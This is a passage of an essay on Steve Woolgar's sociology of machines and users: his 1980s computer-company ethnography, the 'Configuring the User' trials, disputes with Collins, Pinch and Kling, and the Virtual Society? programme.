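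Joerges preferred to say that machines act but are not actors. He argued that people transfer patterns of action to clocks, sailing ships and computers alike, and that sociologists should look at what all these machines do before deciding that the ones that talk are special. He added that nobody had yet shown people sustaining a social relationship with a computer. That was a fair comment in 1990 but no longer is, since many people now confide in chatbots. It is still unclear whether the chatbot is a party to the relationship or only its object.

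### Woolgar and Collins on what machines lack

In 1987 Woolgar returned to the subject in a chapter about sociologists' critiques of cognitivism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Vinkhuyzen and Whalen, who studied an expert system for service technicians, quote the chapter's historical argument. As long as machines mostly extended the powers of the body, people could say reasoning and understanding made humans unique, but AI researchers were trying to build machines with those abilities. Arguments about what a technology can do are therefore also arguments about what humans can do and what they are morally entitled to.

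The history is slightly oversimplified, since Charles Babbage was designing calculating machines in the nineteenth century, but the conclusion does not depend on it. A sociologist who claims that machines will never manage some task is also making a claim about what a human being is, and Woolgar wanted to examine such claims before making any himself.

Collins took up the subject in the next chapter of the same book. His view of machines came from his early study of laser builders. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he says that his books on AI started from the same idea, that people acquire knowledge through socialisation and not by receiving packets of information. An expert system contains only what experts can put into words. Collins thought such systems could still be useful, because a user who already belongs to the experts' community can supply the rest. The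 missing knowledge causes serious trouble when the users are not experts.

In *Artificial Experts*, Collins extended the point to machines in general, arguing that they seem capable because people help them and overlook their mistakes. A calculator may convert somebody's height into centimetres to six decimal places, and the user rounds the answer without thinking.

Collins also disagreed with the best-known philosophical critic of AI, Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins's counterexample was Madeleine, a severely disabled woman who had never fed herself or reached out to help herself, yet spoke eloquently and was very well read. Collins thought she needed a place in society far more than she needed a typical body. A machine would also need a place in society, and nobody knew how to build a machine that could be socialised.

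In the Cardiff School of Social Sciences slides, from about 2016, he concluded that no computer could yet pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that none would in the foreseeable future. He argued that even a system that constantly read everything on the internet would not count as socialised, because it would rank sources by popularity and so take anti-vaccine websites seriously. But he also wrote that the sociological critique might be "becoming less secure".

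Language models now converse at length on almost any subject, and they are reasonably good at telling a clinical trial from an anti-vaccine website. Collins could reply that they learned this from an enormous record of people talking to one another, which is a kind of immersion in society. If so, he was right that machines needed such immersion but overestimated how hard it would be to provide. That would be a respectable result for his theory, though the theory would have been little help in predicting what machines would be unable to do.

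Woolgar made no such forecast, so later events cannot prove him wrong. He also explained much less than Collins did about why the machines of the 1980s failed.

The "epistemological chicken" dispute is already visible in these two chapters. Collins says in the slides that methodological relativism is enough for his studies of physics, but that his work on AI needs social constructivism as a principle. He had to treat the social nature of human knowledge as a fact to explain what machines lacked. This is gerrymandering by Woolgar and Pawluch's standard, but it also gave Collins a claim definite enough to test.

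### Programs that make discoveries

In 1989 Peter Slezak, a philosopher in Sydney, argued that computer programs that discover scientific laws are empirical evidence that refutes the sociologists' strong programme. The most famous such program was BACON, which Stuart, in *The Role of Imagination in Social Scientific Discovery*, credits with finding Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. A program has no career or class interests. If it can get from the data to Kepler's law, the argument goes, then Kepler's own discovery of the law doesn't need a social explanation either.

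Slezak's argument is weakest on the data, because he considers only BACON's run and leaves out the human work before and after it. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to go round the sun to its distance from the sun. Before the program could find this law, people had to decide that the two quantities belonged together, measure them and supply clean figures. Afterwards, somebody had to recognise the answer. BACON's programmers also knew which laws there were to find.

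Slezak's argument also assumes that the computer is outside society, an assumption Woolgar had asked sociologists to re-examine in his 1985 proposal. If programs and programmers form one community, a discovery by BACON is as social as one by Kepler. But this defence of the strong programme is rather too easy, because it would mean that no machine could ever count as evidence against the programme.

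The part of the reply that says a program's makers supplied the answer has since weakened. BACON rediscovered old laws, but Stuart also lists KnIT, a program that by 2014 had identified features of a molecule important for cancer prevention. AI systems now produce results that nobody knew beforehand, so their makers can't have supplied them. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results matter, so Slezak's conclusion doesn't follow, but the share of the work that sociologists can attribute to people around the machine is shrinking.

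Slezak (1994) remained critical in *Sociology of Scientific Knowledge and Science Education Part 2*, calling the view of science in *Laboratory Life* an "extravagant deconstructionist nihilism" and worrying about its effect on science teaching.

### Machines as social actors

Other sociologists were giving machines a larger role at about the same time. In a study of a failed French electric car, Callon listed electrons and catalysts among the actors, alongside consumers and ministries, because the project could fail if any of them did not do what it needed. In 1988 Latour published an essay on the sociology of a door-closer under the name Jim Johnson. Alan Wolfe took the opposite side in 1991, arguing, as The Washington Spectator recounts, that machines cannot act in ambiguous situations and that the human ability to interpret them is the core of intelligence. More recently, Lindgren and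 Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that researchers treat people and technologies as social actors "on equal terms". In 1985 Woolgar had already considered treating machines as subjects.

Researchers can now also put AI agents in groups and watch whether one agent's habits spread to the rest. If they do, the agents' behaviour depends on the other agents around them, and a sociologist has more to study than the behaviour of programmers. This would make Woolgar's question seem much less eccentric than it did in 1985, but it would not answer the question, because a habit can spread by imitation alone. Ethnomethodologists, from whom Woolgar learned his trade, look beyond imitation to how people hold one another to account for what they do and expect to have to explain themselves.

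## Computer users, claims about new technology, and later work on algorithms and AI

When Woolgar proposed a sociology of machines in 1985, he had not yet studied any machines closely. He soon got the chance because British funders put large sums into research on new technologies in the 1980s. He recalls in Mikami and Woolgar that he "saw opportunities there" and began ethnographic studies of information technology companies. He also wrote at the time that information technology was "just the latest excuse for doing social science".

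The best-known result of Woolgar's research on computer users is "Configuring the User", his chapter in John Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). The ESRC funded the research through its programme on information and communication technologies.

### Eighteen months in a computer company

The firm, which Woolgar does not name, was a medium-sized manufacturer of microcomputers, mainly for education. It was about 14 years old, and its turnover had been growing by about 35% a year. It claimed more than half of the market, as did its main competitors. Woolgar joined for 18 months as a project manager's assistant, which gave him a reason to talk to every department. His project, known inside the company as DNS, was a range of personal computers built around the new 286 chip and later sold as the Stratus 286.

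Woolgar treated the machine, metaphorically, as a text that designers write and users read, so that what the machine is for depends on the reading. He chose the metaphor because it goes against intuition, since what a machine does usually looks too obvious to need interpreting. He also argued that the organisation of a text makes some readings much easier than others, so users can't read a computer in any way they like. Here he followed the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who had analysed how a written account leads its readers to conclude that somebody is mentally ill.

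For Woolgar, designing a computer includes "configuring the user", which means defining who the users are and setting limits on what they are likely to do. The computer's sockets, manual, required keystrokes and warranty all help to do this.

Everyone in the company talked about "the user" in the singular, although they hoped to sell to primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices. Departments disagreed about who understood this person. A technical writer asked the marketing department about the target market and found that it had no list. Technical support, which took the complaints, thought the engineers knew nothing about users. Staff told a story about a school that had left its computer in the box for up to four months because the people there were too scared to unpack it. People in engineering argued that users' wishes were a poor guide because users knew only about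 what was already on sale. Woolgar's explanation is that the singular gave the staff somebody to contrast themselves with.

Woolgar found out how much the contrast between company insiders and users mattered when he offered to play a novice in a test of the new machine. A colleague took him for an ordinary member of the project team, and she angrily told him that nobody in the company could possibly see things as a user did.

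### The case and the wrong socket

The computer's case marked the same division physically. Engineers worked with machines whose insides lay open on the bench. User Products, the section that ran the tests, wanted a machine in its case because that was what a user would expect. The section had to wait because there was only one prototype case, and the product engineers thought lending it was too risky. New employees spent an hour on the assembly line putting a computer together, and Woolgar was amazed that anyone let him touch the parts. Customers found labels warning them that opening the case would void the guarantee and might electrocute them. Woolgar concluded that the boundary of the machine stood for the boundary of the company, since insiders knew what was inside and users got only the approved forms of access.

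This argument is persuasive about the staff but less so about the labels, which any manufacturer would need because live parts are dangerous. An engineer who read the passage offered the counterexample of a user so isolated that he often had to reconfigure his machine himself, and who learned its insides well but knew nothing about the company. Woolgar replied in a note that isolation had in a sense made the man part of the company. If that reply is allowed, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the idea.

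The trials took place early in 1989 in the sitting room of a Victorian terraced house near the factory, with coffee, a television and a video camera. User Products had considered recruiting polytechnic students but feared leaks, so it found six subjects through contacts in the company: two night-shift workers, a psychologist, a technical writer, the head of User Products and, despite his earlier scolding, Woolgar. The testers wanted users to behave naturally and kept interrupting to make sure they did, with instructions such as "Just do it as if you were doing it normally."

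In one trial, a woman named Ruth had to connect a printer. She compared the back of the computer with the instructions for some time, then said she must be "extremely thick". Nina, the tester, looked and found that the lead belonged to one of the firm's earlier ranges and would not fit the new one. Ruth was relieved, and Nina said the testers had been silly to ask her.

Until Nina identified the lead, everyone in the room could treat the episode as a test of Ruth. In retrospect it became a test of the computer. Woolgar points out that people usually blame the user when a novice has trouble with an established product, and the machine when an expert has trouble with a prototype. In these trials neither the computer nor its user had a settled character, so the participants had to work out both at once.

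In keeping with his interest in reflexivity, he then criticized his own analysis as "specist", because his transcript recorded every mutter from the humans but left out the computer, which "must have known that the plug was not going to fit". He jokingly asked what made readers so sure that a human had written the 1991 chapter, and closed with a letter from one Stratus to another.

The chapter's jokes may make readers doubt its other details. To show that ideas about the boundaries of a person vary, the chapter describes two African peoples, the Irku and the Prurati, who appear to be inventions. The ethnographer it cites on the Irku is called Menteur, French for "liar". The transcripts do not seem to be parody, because parts of them are too dull.

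### Users also configure designers

In *Reconfiguring the user*, Mackay, Carne and colleagues took up Woolgar's idea in a study of Rapid Application Development, a software development method that involves users heavily throughout. They argued that researchers should look at how users decode a technology as well as how producers encode it. In their account, designers do configure users, but users and the designers' own organisations also configure designers.

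During Woolgar's fieldwork, one subject had trouble with a diagram on page 34 of the guide. A technical writer heard about this and redrew the diagram for the next draft. Woolgar accepts that some users will find uses nobody intended, although he expects the company to dismiss these as bizarre.

The objection is right, although Rapid Application Development is a favourable case for it, since the method exists to give users influence. Woolgar watched from inside the company, mostly before the product went on sale, and the influence would naturally look one-sided from there. A study that began with the school that was afraid to open the box might have looked very different.

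### The "Woolgar Formula"

In the mid-1980s Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed the social construction of technology (SCOT), an approach that applies the sociology of scientific knowledge to machines almost step by step. Different social groups understand a device differently, much as scientists disagree about a finding. They argue and negotiate until most of them accept one version, a stage that SCOT researchers call closure. The bicycle reached closure when people settled on two wheels of similar size and gave up the penny-farthing.

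Woolgar attacked this "turn to technology" in a 1991 article. He explains in Mikami and Woolgar that the idea seemed "a good thing to try" but also "hopelessly unreflexive". In his view, Pinch and Bijker had borrowed a formula from the study of science without asking how the new subject might change their methods. Sociologists were satisfied that they had dealt with scientific knowledge, their hardest case, and he thought they should have looked for a harder one next. He also told Mikami, half-jokingly, that the Bolsheviks had first used acronyms for social control, and that new ones in STS should make people wary.

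Pinch called his 1993 reply "Turn, Turn, and Turn Again: The Woolgar Formula". As the title suggests, Woolgar had a repeatable procedure too. He waited for colleagues to take a new approach, then pointed out what they had failed to question. The charge is fair, and it also applies to "Configuring the User", which takes a way of analysing documents and tries it on computers. Woolgar's defence is that he was exploring the metaphor and looking for its limits, whereas SCOT merely applied a method. The difference is real but small. Repetition isn't much of a fault anyway, because researchers learn whether an approach works by trying it on different cases, such as bicycles, lamps and missiles.

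Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* classes Woolgar, Collins and the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach together as "strong" social constructivists. Strong constructivists, in Brey's sense, explain a technology entirely by how people interpret and negotiate over it, and attribute no properties or effects to the technology itself. Milder constructivists agree that social choices shape technologies but accept that the technologies themselves have effects.

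### What a gun does

Woolgar took the strong position furthest in *The Machine at Work* (1997), written with Keith Grint, a sociologist of work. They argued that no one can establish a machine's capacities independently of how people describe and interpret it. They called their view "post-essentialism" because they rejected the idea that a technology has an essence that determines what it can do.

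Rob Kling, an American computer scientist who studied computers in organisations, had already challenged them on this in 1992. Using guns as his example, he pointed out that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with roses than with bullets, whatever people say about either. If Grint and Woolgar could not account for that difference, their approach left out something important about technology.

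They replied the same year in an article subtitled "What's Social about Being Shot?". Grint and Woolgar argued that nobody has access to what a gun does except through accounts of it, not that a soldier could survive by interpreting the bullet differently. People disagree about whether to blame the gun or the person holding it. A doctor or coroner usually establishes the cause of death, and experts can differ about that too. Even the statement that a man has been shot is a description that somebody makes and others accept.

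All of this may be true, but it does not answer Kling. Coroners' verdicts explain how people come to agree that bullets kill, but not why armies buy rifles rather than roses, or why a man alone in a forest dies of a gunshot wound before anyone has described it. The argument about TRF in *Laboratory Life* has the same gap, because it gives the history of a belief in place of an account of the substance itself.

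The wrong-socket trial also counts against Woolgar. The chapter explains very well how the people in the room decided whether to blame Ruth, the testers or the computer, but no decision of theirs could make the lead fit. If sockets had no capacities of their own, companies could hardly use them to limit what users do, and the idea of configuring the user depends on those limits.

Grint and Woolgar's position is more convincing for computers than for guns. A bullet does much the same thing to anyone it hits, whereas the effect of a school computer depends on whether a teacher is confident enough to unpack it. Kling chose an example in which interpretation matters least. It matters a great deal for most claims about what computers will do to offices or classrooms, and Grint and Woolgar were right to distrust people who announced the effects in advance.

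The dispute also has a political side. Brey reports that strong constructivists hope to help people change a technology by showing how it could have been otherwise. He finds no convincing evidence that this works, and notes that powerful groups can use the same analysis. He suggests that researchers would help weaker groups more by describing a technology's real impacts from those groups' point of view, and cites Kling in support. This seems right, because people who think a machine is harming them have little use for an analyst who declines to say whether it is.

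### A question mark and five rules

By the mid-1990s the British government was spending heavily on research into the effects of the "IT revolution". Woolgar was in San Diego for a year when a colleague emailed him that a new ESRC programme needed a director. He applied and got the job. The programme was already named "Virtual Society: The Social Science of New Electronic Technologies", and was based on the assumption that the new technologies would transform education, banking and social life.

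According to Mikami and Woolgar, Woolgar asked to rewrite the specification, but the ESRC refused because its committees had approved it. He added a question mark after "Virtual Society" instead, and the committees accepted the change. A couple of years later Geoff Robinson, the programme's chair and the head of IBM's research at Hursley, looked at a document and asked whether they had "always had the question mark".

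*Virtual Society?* began in 1997, ran for three or four years and funded 22 projects at British universities. Part of Woolgar's job was to persuade business leaders that they needed academic social science. He expected resistance to his scepticism and often met none. When he told a meeting at BT, the telephone company, that social scientists had to stay sceptical about new technologies, one of its directors replied that BT paid him to do exactly that.

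Woolgar's word for exaggerated claims about computer technologies was "cyberbole", from "cyber" and "hyperbole", and he put it in the subtitle of the programme's book in 2002. He meant gloomy exaggerations as well as cheerful ones. In the opening chapter he offered five "rules of virtuality", and the programme's research gives an example of each:

1. Whether people take up a new technology, and how they use it, depends on their local circumstances. Sally Wyatt and her colleagues drew attention to people who had tried the internet and given it up, whom forecasts of steady growth overlooked.
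2. The fears and risks attached to new technologies fall unevenly on different groups. David Mason's team found that employees worried less about electronic monitoring at work than the academic literature assumed.
3. Virtual activities supplement real ones and do not replace them. Sarah Nettleton's group studied people who looked for support online, and found that they combined it with help from people they knew.
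4. The more virtual, the more real. Electronic contact could lead to extra journeys and meetings, because people who had dealt with one another online then wanted to meet.
5. The more global, the more local. John Hughes and his colleagues watched a bank use computers to standardise its work, and found that the standard procedures still relied on what staff in particular offices knew.

These rules were useful corrections at the height of the dot-com boom, when many people expected distance to stop mattering, but not all of them have held up as general rules. Streaming services replaced video rental shops, which counts against the third. It is also slightly odd that Woolgar proposed five rules, since he had spent years complaining about formulas.

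Janet Vaux's doctoral thesis at CRICT, *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer* (1999), suggests a further difficulty with complaints about hype. Vaux, whom Woolgar supervised with Michael Lynch, studied how people explained and sold AI. AI companies had complained that overselling had damaged their market. Vaux shows that disclaimers of hype had always been part of marketing AI, more so than hype itself. A salesman who warns against exaggerated claims sounds trustworthy, and so sells more. If that is right, attacking cyberbole doesn't put a critic outside the market.

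Vaux also argues that there is no neutral information about a technology, even as an ideal against which to measure hype. This goes too far, because a firm that buys an expert system to diagnose faults can count how many it diagnoses correctly. People may argue about what counts as a fault, but they will usually agree often enough to tell whether the salesman misled them.

### Algorithms and surgery

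Woolgar returned to automated decisions in Mikami and Woolgar, where he called algorithms "a new hot topic". He had recently attended a meeting about them at Linköping with Donald MacKenzie, who studies financial markets. Some of the Linköping researchers were looking at state bodies that search surveillance data for likely terrorists or try to predict the spread of a disease. Woolgar was interested in how the people using such a system "outsource the responsibility for a decision to a mathematical formula". He thought STS researchers could expose the assumptions behind these systems while working with the people who build them.

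The remark takes up only a few lines of the interview, but it continues his work on the usability trials, where participants had to decide whether Ruth or the machine was to blame for a failure. With an algorithm, an official can say that the formula chose whom to search. But somebody still picked the data and set the score that triggers a search, and a court or a parliament can hold that person to account. "Outsource" is therefore a better description of what officials may be trying to do than of what they achieve.

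His most recent known interest in AI is in medicine. After Latour's death in 2022, Woolgar was due to speak at a celebration of his old collaborator in Paris but fell ill. The organisers published a summary of the talk, *Six anecdotes in search of a theory*, with a biographical note that described him as researching the use of AI in surgery and "worrying about the limits of provocation". The note gives no details of the kind of surgery or the aim of the research.

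He does not appear to have published anything from this research. His publication list at Linköping ends in 2022 with pieces on neuromarketing, ontological gerrymandering and Latour. He also seems to have made no public statement on generative AI or the risks of AI.
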